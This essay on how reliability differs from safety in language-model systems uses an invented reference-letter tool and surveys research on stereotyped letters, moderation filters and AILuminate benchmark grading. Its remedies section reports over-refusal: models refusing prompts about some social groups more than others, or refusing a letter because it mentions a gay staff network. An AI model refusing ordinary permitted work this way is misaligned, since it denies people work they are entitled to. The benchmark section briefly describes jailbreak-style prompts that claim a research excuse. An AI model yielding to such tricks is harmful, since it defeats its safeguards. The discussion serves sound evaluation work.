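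The letter tool can be misused in a similar but less serious way. A manager who wants to punish an employee for reporting a safety problem could write notes full of faint praise, and the tool would turn them into a fluent, well-formatted letter that covers every point.

Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from a hostile environment, from safety, which protects the environment from the system. By that distinction, the vindictive manager's use of the letter tool is mainly a safety problem, though it may look like one for the security department. He is an authorised user who hasn't attacked the tool, the tool works normally, and the person in danger is outside it.

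### Unreliable but safe

A system can fail often without hurting anyone if its designers make it fail into a harmless state. Engineers call this fail-safe design. If a railway signal turns red whenever it loses power, frequent power failures will delay many trains but won't cause a collision.

Dobbe gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, which can be expensive. But airlines can update them with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, so a bad forecast needn't put an aircraft in danger. The forecasting model is an unreliable component in a safe system. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning engineering, recommends assuming that every model will make mistakes and designing the rest of the system so that they do little damage, for example by making actions reversible or by having a separate program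 block dangerous ones.

People can also be unreliable but safe. *Engineering a Safer World* counts operators as unreliable whenever they depart from their procedures, even if following the procedure would cause an accident and they depart from it for that reason. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station contributed to the accident there by following their training. Leveson complains that managers praise departures from procedure when they turn out well and punish them as "unreliable" when they don't.

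Fail-safe design needs a safe state to fall back on, and there isn't always one. Operators can shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, but a pilot can't switch off an aircraft in flight. For language models, the usual equivalent of shutting down is refusing to answer. That works well enough for the letter tool, since the manager can write the letter himself, although he may use the same stereotypes. But refusing is unsafe when someone asks a chatbot how to stop heavy bleeding.

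Ariane 5, a European rocket, failed on its first flight in 1996 partly because of a shutdown that was meant to be safe. Its guidance computer was designed to switch itself off after an unexpected error and let an identical backup take over. This makes sense when a part breaks, because the same part in the backup probably still works. But this error came from the software, which was the same in both computers. Both shut down as designed, and the rocket lost its guidance, veered off course and exploded. A company that checks its letters with a second copy of the model that wrote them has a similar weakness, because both copies may make the same mistakes.

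### When more reliability makes a system less safe

Leveson also argues that reliability and safety can conflict, and gives the example of a tank of pressurised gas. A stronger tank will burst less often, but when it does, the pressure inside will be higher, so the explosion may do more damage.

Whether the stronger tank is less safe depends on how often each tank bursts and how many people each explosion injures. To use invented figures, suppose an ordinary tank bursts once in 100 years and injures two people, an average of 0.02 injuries a year. A stronger tank bursts once in 500 years. If that explosion injures 20 people, the average rises to 0.04 and the stronger tank is less safe, but if it injures five, the average falls to 0.01 and the stronger tank is safer. The example shows that strengthening a component can reduce safety, not that it usually does. A more useful lesson from *Safety*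 is that a valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make even a thin-walled tank safe.

Something similar can happen when people stop checking a system because it has worked well. In April 1999, an American rocket put a Milstar military satellite into a useless orbit because an engineer had entered one number incorrectly in the rocket's software. The programme office had halved its monitoring of software development and testing since 1994 because it judged the software to be mature and stable. On launch day the readings were visibly wrong, but nobody had the job of watching them.

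The letter tool's managers could make the same mistake. In this invented example, one draft in 100 contains a serious error, and the managers read carefully and catch nine out of ten. One letter in 1,000 goes out with a serious error, or 200 a year. The supplier then improves the model so that only one draft in 500 has a serious error. The managers come to trust it, start skimming, and catch only one error in five. Now one letter in 625 goes out with a serious error, or 320 a year. The model is five times as reliable, but the system that includes the managers sends out more letters with serious errors.

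### Intent, alignment and safety

AI researchers often discuss safety in terms of alignment, which means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf thinks this confuses safety with meeting a system requirement. In engineering, a system requirement is something a system must do to satisfy the intentions or needs of the people with a stake in it. Khlaaf considers alignment a type of system requirement because human values and intentions are among those needs. Safety engineers suppose that the system does what people wanted, and look for the harm that could follow from that as well as from failures along the way.

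The company's managers wanted to save time and have their points covered, and the tool does both. It would be odd to call it misaligned with the managers when it passes on information about an employee's illness, because they put that information in the notes. But the employee had a different interest, which nobody asked her about.

An advocate of alignment could reply that "human values" include the employee's, and that a properly aligned model would have left the illness out. This is a reasonable answer to the narrow version of Khlaaf's argument, which is about the intentions of designers and customers. But a model with excellent values could still do harm if, for example, it didn't know who would read the letter, or that the employer it was writing to had a history of turning away people who have been ill. Khlaaf anticipates the reply and says developers need risk assessments and oversight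 however good the system's intent, since well-intentioned specifications also have unexpected consequences.

Khlaaf goes further and says that alignment shouldn't count even as a subset of safety, which seems too strong. A model that ignores an instruction to stop is hazardous in many settings, and training it to obey removes that hazard. This kind of alignment work contributes to safety as better brakes do. Khlaaf's more important point still holds, which is that a developer can't show a model is safe just by showing that it does what people want.

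### Putting safety into the specification

One objection is that this argument depends on careless specifications. If the company adds the clause "the letter must not harm anyone", every harmful letter counts as a failure, and a tool that rarely fails will rarely harm anyone. Reliability then includes safety, and the distinction between them seems to depend only on how the specification was written.

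A tester can see whether a letter fits on one page but can't see whether it meets the clause, because any harm would happen weeks later in another company's office. To test the drafts, the company has to turn the clause into things that a person or program can check on the page, such as "the letter names no illness". Somebody must first work out how a letter might hurt the person it describes, using STPA or some other hazard analysis. The company therefore has to do most of the safety work before anyone can measure this improved reliability.

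The new clauses also cover only the hazards found in the analysis. They remove those hazards from S, but unknown hazards stay in the overlap. With the invented figures from earlier, a ban on naming illnesses would lower the tool's measured reliability from 99.9 per cent to about 98.9 per cent, even though the letters it wrote would be the same. The ban would not cover stereotypes, because nobody had identified them as a hazard.

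A clause that is right in one setting may be wrong in another. The ban on naming an illness protects an employee who is applying for a job. If she needs a letter to support a disability claim, the same ban could cost her the benefits.

Safety requirements can conflict with each other. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must not open unless the train is standing at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. Most useful systems cannot satisfy an absolute ban on harm, since even an honest but lukewarm job reference may lose someone a job. The company would have to change its clause to "no more harm than is tolerable", and someone would then have to decide how much that is.

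Part of the disagreement is only about what "specification" means. Anyone who includes unwritten requirements in it will find "reliable but unsafe" a contradiction, but the letters are equally harmful under either definition. A supplier who advertises 99.9 per cent reliability, however, has measured it against a written specification, and a customer can ask what that contained. Whether it covered the hazards that matter is a question of fact, whichever definition is used.

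The objection also contains good practical advice about writing safety requirements down. Leveson separates requirements, which come from a system's purpose, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of achieving it. A chemical plant has to make chemicals without poisoning the neighbours. Engineers often leave the constraints out. According to Leveson's spacecraft study, software specifications rarely describe what the software must not do, and industry standards often forbid such negative statements, although most safety requirements are easiest to write that way. If a company did the analysis and wrote the constraints into its specification, its reliability figure would be real evidence of safety, within the limits of that analysis.

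### Whether a model alone can be safe

Dobbe draws the stronger conclusion that an AI model can't be safe in isolation, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. *Safety* claims that a model by itself can't be unsafe. The two claims are compatible, because if safety belongs to systems, a model on its own, like a valve that isn't connected to anything, is neither safe nor unsafe.

But Dobbe also says that general-purpose AI systems are "in some ways" fundamentally unsafe. This follows from the system view only with the further premise that systems built for almost any purpose become too complex for anyone to understand or control. Dobbe supports this premise by pointing out that even their developers can't explain how large models work. The concern is serious, and it supports Dobbe's advice to prefer simpler models where lives are at stake. But unlike the claim about isolated models,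 which is a matter of definition, this is a claim about how hard such systems are to make safe, and evidence could count against it.

There are good reasons to build safeguards into the model itself. One model may be part of thousands of products, and its developer can remove a hazard from all of them at once, which many of the companies that build those products could not do themselves. Some outputs, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, are hazardous in almost any setting, so the developer can decide that the model shouldn't produce them without knowing where it will be used. And if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, people can run it without the filters and procedures that a product would include.

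Kroll and colleagues regard good results on tests of fairness, robustness and alignment as necessary for responsible design, but say these do not establish safety on their own. They also think many technical approaches shift responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and users. Dobbe has a similar worry about reports that describe harm from malfunctions as "unintended" by the user. Once developers know a model malfunctions in a certain way, the harm is foreseeable to them, and they shouldn't leave it to an ordinary user to spot the problem.

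A developer could abuse the system view in the same way, by claiming that safety depends entirely on the setting and is therefore the customer's concern. Neither Leveson nor Dobbe supports this claim, because the developer is part of the system too. If the supplier of the letter tool's model knows that the model describes women and men differently, it is better placed to correct this than a manager who sees one letter at a time.

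So Dobbe is right that nobody should call a model safe without saying what it is for. Work on the model itself still matters for safety. A developer can test how often a model gives instructions for a nerve agent, and the result is useful to everyone who builds on the model. It measures how reliably the model meets one safety constraint under the conditions of the test.

Khlaaf suggests that AI developers could make larger claims without overstating them by stating the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Developers of self-driving cars already do this with an "operational design domain", which might specify certain roads, speeds and weather. Khlaaf wants the same for other AI systems because a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its overall risk. A supplier could then claim that its model was acceptably safe for drafting letters that a manager reads and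 corrects. The company using the model would still have to check whether its managers read and correct the letters.

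## Well-formed text that perpetuates stereotypes

A letter can be grammatical, on topic and correctly laid out, and still praise a woman for her warmth where it would have praised a man for his ability. The argument that a tool which writes such letters is reliable but unsafe has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The company's specification asks for well-formed letters that match the personnel records and cover the manager's notes.
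2. A stereotyped letter can satisfy that specification.
3. A stereotyped letter is a hazard.
4. The resulting risk is above the tolerable level.
5. So the tool can be reliable and unsafe at the same time.

This applies Leveson's general point about reliability to text. Premise 1 is true because the example says so, but the other three need evidence.

### What higher reliability does to the numbers

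In an invented example, 2 per cent of well-formed letters are stereotyped, and the software discards malformed letters without harming anyone. If r is the tool's reliability, the share of requests that end in a stereotyped letter is 0.02 × r.

| Reliability | Well-formed letters from 200,000 requests | Stereotyped letters issued | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 190,000 | 3,800 | 1.90 per cent |
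| 99.9 per cent | 199,800 | 3,996 | 2.00 per cent |

The failure rate falls by a factor of 50, but the company issues 196 more stereotyped letters a year. The earlier estimate of 20 lost jobs implied one lost job for every 200 stereotyped letters, so the additional letters would lead to about one more lost job a year.

The increase is small, and it happens only because the discarded letters could do no harm. If managers asked for a new draft whenever one was malformed, 2 per cent of requests would end in a stereotyped letter at either level of reliability. Even perfect reliability would leave 4,000 stereotyped letters a year, and the company can reduce that number only by lowering the 2 per cent rate.

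Malformed letters might also do harm if managers send them out anyway. Suppose one in 1,000 makes a candidate look careless and miss out on a job. At 95 per cent reliability, 19 candidates a year would miss out because of stereotypes and ten because of malformed letters. At 99.9 per cent, about 20 would miss out because of stereotypes and almost none because of malformed letters. Higher reliability would reduce the total by about nine a year, but it could never bring it below about 20.

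### Stereotypes in letters that pass

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from an experiment in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) swapped the names and pronouns in Wikipedia biographies, so that each career belonged to a woman in one version and a man in the other. They then asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model from Stanford, to write a recommendation letter from each version.

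They counted a letter as successful if it wasn't empty, had no long unbroken strings of characters and contained the word "recommend". ChatGPT met this very loose specification every time, producing 6,028 letters, while Alpaca met it only 70 per cent of the time, leaving 4,228.

A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic (about leading, achieving or taking the initiative) or communal (about helping and getting on with people). Both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences for men than for women. ChatGPT's text about men was also more positive, and Alpaca's was more formal.

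The test statistics for agentic language are very large, at 10.5 for ChatGPT and 8.4 for Alpaca, but such statistics grow with the number of letters. Assuming half the letters were about women, the differences are about 0.27 and 0.26 standard deviations. With either model, a random letter about a man would be more agentic than a random letter about a woman roughly 58 per cent of the time. The two models were therefore about equally biased, although one met the specification far more often.

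Some individual pairs differed much more. Given the same biography, ChatGPT called a woman "great to work with" and a man "a standout in the industry". The models also invented details, which were often more stereotyped than the rest of the letter. In both models, the invented sentences about women were less agentic than the women's letters as a whole. The company could remove part of the bias by requiring letters to include only what is in the notes, which it should do for accuracy anyway. This rule wouldn't affect how the tool phrases what is in the notes.

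The experiment has some weaknesses. Wan and colleagues used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and they trained their classifier on examples written by ChatGPT, so what it labels "agentic" partly reflects how ChatGPT uses the word. However, a second team also reports experimental evidence of gender bias in ChatGPT's recommendation letters (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, *What's in a Name?*, 2024).

A company could check its own tool by copying the design that Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) used with ChatGPT-5.0 in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts about would-be surgeons, identical except for the name and pronouns, and compared the letters on 32 measures of language. The company would need more pairs, because 30 are enough to find a difference of about half a standard deviation but would usually miss one of 0.27 standard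 deviations, which takes more than 100 pairs. It should also choose one measure in advance, because if it tries 32, one or two will probably appear to differ by chance.

The stereotype can also come from the manager. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes a study in which human-written feedback on medical students used words about family and children more often for women. If a manager's notes mention an employee's children, the specification requires the tool to mention them too.

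Premise 2 holds for differences of emphasis, added praise and stereotypes already in the notes, but not for every stereotyped letter. If the notes praise a woman's technical judgement and the letter leaves that out, the letter breaks the specification and counts as a failure.

### Models that reject stereotypes and still write them

Newer evidence comes mostly from stories written by models. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models for short stories about a character with one fixed trait, such as an engineer on the way to a job interview, and let the models choose everything else. Other models then recorded traits such as each character's sex, religion and profession.

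A single story about a male engineer is not a problem, so the researchers looked for traits that appeared together more often than chance would explain. All 17 models produced such patterns. Some were harmless, such as teenagers having only a basic education, and others were more debatable, such as manual workers being men.

The researchers then described each pattern to the model that had produced it and asked whether it was a harmful stereotype. The models mostly accepted their own patterns about disability and immigration status as reasonable, but often rejected those about gender, religion and profession.

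Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that the models "know better" but write biased stories anyway. A simpler explanation is that training models to answer questions about stereotypes hasn't carried over to the separate task of writing stories. Either way, the company would learn little about its letters by asking the model whether women are less technical than men.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of the same kind and covers more recent models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. It analysed about 650,000 stories written by 23 models in ten languages. The study kept associations that were statistically significant and at least twice as common as expected. For example, if 10 per cent of all characters worked in finance but 25 per cent of Jewish characters did (invented figures), the association would be 2.5 times as common as expected, and the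 study would keep it if it was also statistically significant.

They showed the associations to 247 people in Britain and classed each as harmful if its median rating was at least four out of five. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, along with about 200 harmless ones. All 23 models tended to put non-binary characters in the arts, 12 put Jewish characters in finance, and three put women in administrative jobs. Yet Claude Opus scores 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias in which models answer multiple-choice questions.

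These counts measure how many stereotypes a model has, not how often it writes them, so they can't replace the 2 per cent in the letter tool's calculation. The threshold of twice the expected frequency also makes some gender stereotypes hard to detect. If half of all characters are men, a model would have to make every engineer a man to reach it. A model could therefore make most engineers men and still have few recorded gender associations.

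The company couldn't count on a better model to solve the problem. Le Jeune and colleagues found no detectable difference in harmful associations between larger and smaller models, and more capable models had slightly more of them, if anything. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Recruiters who read letters from many employers may therefore see the same stereotype repeatedly, even if each employer uses a different supplier.

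A test in English could also miss a problem in the company's Italian office. In about half of the cases where a model produced a harmful association, it did so in only one or two of the ten languages.

### Whether the letter is a failure after all

If the model's developer forbids stereotyping, someone could object that the woman's letter is a failure, so premise 2 is false. Whether that objection holds depends partly on what the developer's rules cover. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) compared what several developers had published by then about their safety training. OpenAI's training of ChatGPT focused on hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Meta's list for Llama 2 included discrimination, under "hateful and harmful activities". Some other developers mentioned no particular harms. Leidinger and Rogers thought stereotyping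 would most likely fall under a catch-all category such as "hate", but the woman's letter isn't hateful.

A developer could instead explicitly forbid stereotyping. The woman's letter might then fail the developer's specification but still meet the company's. The company could also copy the rule into its own specification. As with any fuller specification, the rule helps only if somebody can tell which letters break it.

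It is unusually difficult to write a rule that counts stereotyping as a failure. Suppose 40 per cent of the sentences in men's letters are agentic, compared with 35 per cent in women's (invented figures). The tool treats women and men differently, but no single letter can be identified as the failure, because many women's letters will be more agentic than the average man's. The rule can only apply to a set of letters, for instance by requiring that letters written from the same notes do not differ on average between women and men. Reliability per letter can't include this requirement, so the company would need a second measure, taken over a month's or a year's letters. A tool could then be 99.9 per cent reliable per letter and still fail its annual check.

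Developers and companies often enforce their rules with automatic filters, which judge one message at a time. Even for open hostility, these filters depend heavily on vocabulary. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. They used harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a person quoting a hateful remark in order to condemn it, and hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing. These are the English results:

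| System | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 per cent | 60.7 per cent |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 per cent | 42.1 per cent |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 per cent | 15.0 per cent |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

The word list did worse than guessing, because it flagged a larger share of the harmless statements than of the hateful ones. PolyGuard missed almost no hateful statements but flagged three in five harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated hateful from harmless statements less well than individual native speakers did. The larger models did much better than the small one in nine languages but hardly any better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters. The large Qwen3Guard missed 77 per cent of the hateful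 statements in this form of Hindi.

Experts had written the harmless statements to be confusing, so the systems would flag far fewer ordinary messages. Three of the five systems were also built for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds moderation systems. Still, the results show that these systems have trouble with meaning when the vocabulary is misleading. The letter tool would be a harder case, because the woman's letter contains no hostile meaning for a filter to find.

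### What stereotyped text does to its readers

Premise 3 needs little support because a hazard only has to be capable of leading to harm, and Weidinger and colleagues argue that models can cause both representational and material harm by perpetuating stereotypes. Premise 4 is harder to establish because it depends on how often readers change their beliefs or decisions.

Some of the evidence comes from human-written letters. Wan and colleagues cite research in which agentic language made candidates seem more employable than communal language did. They also cite a study by Dutt and colleagues of letters for geoscience research fellowships, in which women were half as likely as men to receive an "excellent" letter. But differences between real letters, and between the decisions that follow, may partly reflect differences between the candidates. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers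 have to show readers different letters about the same candidate.

Two experiments with AI have come closer to this, both cited in *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of how gender bias passes from language models into students' writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that biased AI writing assistants changed their users' attitudes on social issues. Wilson and colleagues (2025) found that biased AI hiring recommendations changed people's decisions. However, a hiring recommendation states a preference explicitly, while a reference letter that says "warm" instead of "capable" only hints at one. These experiments make it more plausible that stereotyped letters affect hiring, but they don't measure how often they do.

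The study of writing assistants may apply more to the company's managers than to recruiters. A recruiter might read a few of the company's letters in a year, but a manager works with the tool's wording every time an employee leaves. If the tool's descriptions influence how he thinks about the women on his team, they could also affect whom he promotes. The earlier calculation of 20 lost jobs doesn't include effects on promotions.

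That calculation assumed that stereotyped wording changes one decision in 100. If the true figure were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be two jobs a year instead of 20 (all these figures are invented). The managers would save the same thousands of hours of work if the letters weren't stereotyped, so the stereotypes bring no benefit to set against the harm. If there is an easy remedy, even two lost jobs are hard to defend, and premise 4 is strong. Without one, someone might accept that loss for the hours saved, so premise 4 depends on how often stereotyped wording changes a decision, which nobody has measured.

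The letters could also do representational harm, even if nobody missed out on a job because of them. This harm is hard to express as a probability and a severity because it consists of many small changes in what people believe. The company could measure part of it by having one group of recruiters read the tool's letters and another group read letters without the stereotypes. It could then ask both groups how capable they think women engineers are. If the answers differed, the company would have evidence of harm, but it would still have to decide how serious the difference was.

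### Generalisations that are accurate

A pattern in a model's writing can be common in real life and still reinforce a harmful stereotype. Most builders are men, so a model that writes mostly about male builders could be defended as realistic. Most secretaries are women too, but a reader who only meets female secretaries in stories may conclude that the job isn't for men. It therefore makes sense that the raters in *StereoTales* answered separate questions about whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype and whether it is common in real life.

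Accuracy matters most when someone asks about a group. If a researcher wants to know what share of builders are women, the model should give the real figure. Refusing would make the imbalance harder to study and to change.

A reference letter is about one person, and the recruiter expects it to report what the manager has seen. Suppose 60 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men at the company are unusually good at working with others. Women there would be better at this on average, but a tool that praised every woman and no man for it would wrongly praise 40 per cent of the women and leave out praise that half the men deserved. When the manager's notes about two people are the same, the tool has no basis for describing them differently.

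Even in fiction, the defence works only if the model matches the real proportions. A program that always chose the most likely character would portray a profession that is 60 per cent male as entirely male. The real proportions may also result from earlier discrimination. If a company has few senior women because its managers used to pass them over, describing its senior staff as mostly men is accurate but a poor guide to whom the company should promote next.

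### Remedies that cause other harms

The simplest way for a model to avoid writing a stereotype is to refuse, but models can refuse more often for some of the groups they are supposed to protect than for others. In early 2024, Leidinger and Rogers had seven open models complete questions about 171 social groups, with openings such as "Why are" followed by the name of a group. Llama 2 refused 72 per cent of the prompts. Falcon refused none and gave 162 toxic responses out of 4,176, while no other model gave more than 12.

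The results for Starling, another of the models, suggest that a model doesn't need to refuse so much. It refused only 7 per cent of the prompts, gave no toxic responses and was the most positive of the seven about the groups. However, toxicity is a crude measure, and a politely worded stereotype would not count as toxic.

The word "gay" led several models to refuse prompts, but they seldom refused those about bisexual or asexual people. Most models also refused more often for groups of women than for groups of men. Adding a safety instruction raised Llama 2's refusals to 99 per cent, but Falcon's toxic responses rose to 222 and Sailor's rose from 12 to 60. Developers have since replaced these small models, so the figures are out of date, but the same problem could still affect the letter tool. If a manager's notes said that an employee ran the gay staff network, a model that reacted to the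 word might refuse to write the letter. The employee would then have to wait for the manager to write it, while colleagues got theirs at once.

Filters can do similar damage when they mistake dialect for offensive language. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers for offensive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The training data was part of the cause, because the people who labelled it were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. A company that made its filter stricter to protect Black employees could therefore block more of what those employees wrote.

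The way someone writes can also affect how a model judges them, as *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports. If the company let employees write the notes for their own letters, it would need to compare letters across dialects as well as names.

An instruction in the prompt takes less work to add than a filter, but its wording matters. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues found that encouraging models to write diverse and inclusive characters made little difference, whereas forbidding stereotypical portrayals reduced the number of harmful associations. The company could forbid such portrayals in its prompt within minutes, but it would have to test whether an instruction that works for stories also works for letters.

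Another option is to hide the employee's sex from the model. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which models choosing between candidates treated women and men differently. Removing the field that stated each candidate's gender reduced the disparity but did not eliminate it, probably because the names still indicated gender.

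The letter tool could go further by replacing the name with a code, removing the pronouns from the notes and putting both back after the model has written the letter. The model could then treat women and men differently only if something else in the notes gave a clue, such as maternity leave or membership of a women's football team. This would remove most of the model's own contribution to the stereotyping, though not the manager's. It would also cost little, which strengthens premise 4, because a company that could do this and didn't would have trouble calling the remaining risk tolerable.

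Banning words such as "warm" and "helpful" would be worse. Some people are warm and helpful, and in nursing or customer service these are qualifications. The ban would hurt candidates whose best qualities could no longer be mentioned, and many of them would be women.

### Whether stereotyping is a safety problem

Some people accept that stereotyped letters are wrong but object to calling them unsafe. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the word came to include such cases. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how harm-related concepts, such as bullying and trauma, gradually broaden. They can expand to cover new kinds of behaviour or milder cases. For example, "bullying" came to include the behaviour of adults at work, as well as acts that were neither repeated nor intentional.

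Fearnley and Habli start from the traditional engineering definition of safety, which covers only harm to health, property and the environment. They argue that safety in AI now also covers new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as damage to people's emotional wellbeing. Stereotyping is one of the new kinds. A British government paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and representational harm among the societal harms of AI, and the country's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) treated biased outputs as relevant to safety.

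Critics think the word "safety" now covers too much. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched it to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti pointed out that the American agency for workplace safety protects people from physical injury and isn't responsible for preventing discrimination or retraining people who lose their jobs. Broad definitions also make it easier for developers to present ordinary model improvements as progress on safety.

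The wider definition also has practical advantages. Fearnley and Habli think it encourages risk assessors to consider more of the ways AI can hurt people, and to say which harms they have considered. Leidinger and Rogers complain that developers' safety training came to focus on legal liability and explicit harm, while the developers' technical reports rarely discussed bias any more. If stereotyping doesn't count as a safety problem, a company with a safety team but no fairness team may have nobody looking for it.

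Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change is good or bad overall, but they ask people to state what they mean by safety. The wider working definition allows the conclusion that the tool is reliable but unsafe, whereas under the traditional one it would be reliable but unfair. That would change which department or regulator was responsible, but the company would still have to compare the letters, because its reliability figure doesn't measure unfairness either.

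The critics are right that different kinds of harm shouldn't be combined into a single "safety" score. If a supplier updates a model so that it writes fewer stereotypes but gives wrong doses of medicine more often, the combined score could rise, although few hospitals would want the new version. Separate results for stereotyping and physical danger would let a hospital and a personnel department each see the risk that matters to them.

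## What safety tests of language models measure

A hospital or a personnel department that wants to know how dangerous a model is will usually start with published benchmarks. Many of these have "safety" or "risk" in their titles, but what a test measures depends on what the testers count. The owners of the letter tool could run four different tests (the results are invented):

| What the testers do | What they measure | Result |
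|---|---|---|
| Check letters against the specification | Reliability, if the requests resemble real ones | 99.9 per cent pass |
| Count letters with stereotyped wording | Hazard rate | 2 per cent |
| Estimate how often such wording costs someone a job, and how bad that is | Risk | About 20 lost jobs a year |
| Follow the candidates and find out who lost a job because of a letter | Harm | 17 lost jobs last year |

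Most published safety tests measure a hazard rate, usually on requests that the testers wrote to provoke bad answers.

### AILuminate from prompt to grade

For version 1.0 of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues report that three suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts, spread evenly over twelve hazard categories. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test. Each prompt is written as if by a malicious or vulnerable user who is not an expert attacker. Some of these users ask directly for what they want, while others know a little about safeguards and try an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

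The system answers each prompt, and a group of language models judges whether the answer breaks the rules. MLCommons trained some of these judges on answers that people had labelled. It doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their judgments, because a developer who knew this could use the same judges as a filter and get a perfect score.

The grade depends on the share of answers that break the rules. Every grade except the top one is relative to a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small open models.

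| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's share |

The result is a hazard rate for malicious and vulnerable users, not a measure of risk. Ghosh and colleagues likewise say they did not develop the categories to assess the risk of actual harm. The overall grade also counts every violation equally. A system that gives legal advice without a disclaimer can get the same overall grade as one that helps just as often with a chemical weapon, although their grades for the separate categories would differ.

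A system's grade can change while the system stays the same. If a system breaks the rules in 4 per cent of its answers and the reference does so in 10 per cent, the system is graded Very Good. If the reference improves to 2 per cent, the same system's grade falls to Fair. Grading this way encourages developers to keep improving, but nobody can tell from either grade whether 4 per cent is tolerable.

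The judges' mistakes also affect the grades. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judges to miss as few dangerous answers as possible, so they wrongly reject many harmless ones. If they rejected 3 per cent of harmless answers (an invented figure), a perfectly safe system would receive 30 times as many rejections as the Excellent grade allows. This may be one reason why no system had earned that grade when MLCommons published its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

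Ghosh and colleagues argue that these mistakes have substantially less effect on the other grades because they also affect the reference. Some effect remains, however. If a system breaks the rules 1 per cent of the time and the reference 4 per cent, the system deserves Very Good. But if 3 per cent of harmless answers are rejected, the measured shares would be about 4 and 7 per cent, and the system would get only Good.

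MLCommons still lists the safety test as version 1.0. The test leaves out bias, which MLCommons says takes a longer context or repeated interactions to detect. The organisation has added tests in French and Chinese and has now tested 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. It also has a draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes several leading models as Good or Very Good "under standard use", a misleading phrase because every user in the test is malicious or vulnerable. The report also says that all the models tested did worse against jailbreaks.

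MLCommons (2026) has also announced an AILuminate assurance programme to help businesses verify that AI systems are "reliable". But a chatbot that refused every request would do very well on the safety test without being reliable in the working sense.

The letter tool needs a different kind of test. Ghosh and colleagues describe early work on one that compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in a person's sex. This is the right comparison, but the test uses a program that rates how positive each answer is. The woman's letter might well pass, because "warm and helpful" is as positive as praise for technical judgement.

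### Pass rates without severity

Most safety benchmarks, like AILuminate, count violations without weighing their severity. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79 per cent) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of those, 14 justify the levels, for instance by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as approximate, but small errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

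They also object when testers call a failure rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. A model that fails on 5 per cent of test prompts about bombs won't give dangerous answers to 5 per cent of its users, because few people ask about bombs. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the category. They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. Two of the four results in their table don't follow from the formula, and the latest version of the paper still has both errors. The last two columns here give the number of answered requests per 100,000 requests of all kinds:

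| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | As printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 1 | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1 per cent | 0.14 per cent | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6 per cent | 0.79 per cent | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8 per cent | 5.93 per cent | 120 | 901 |

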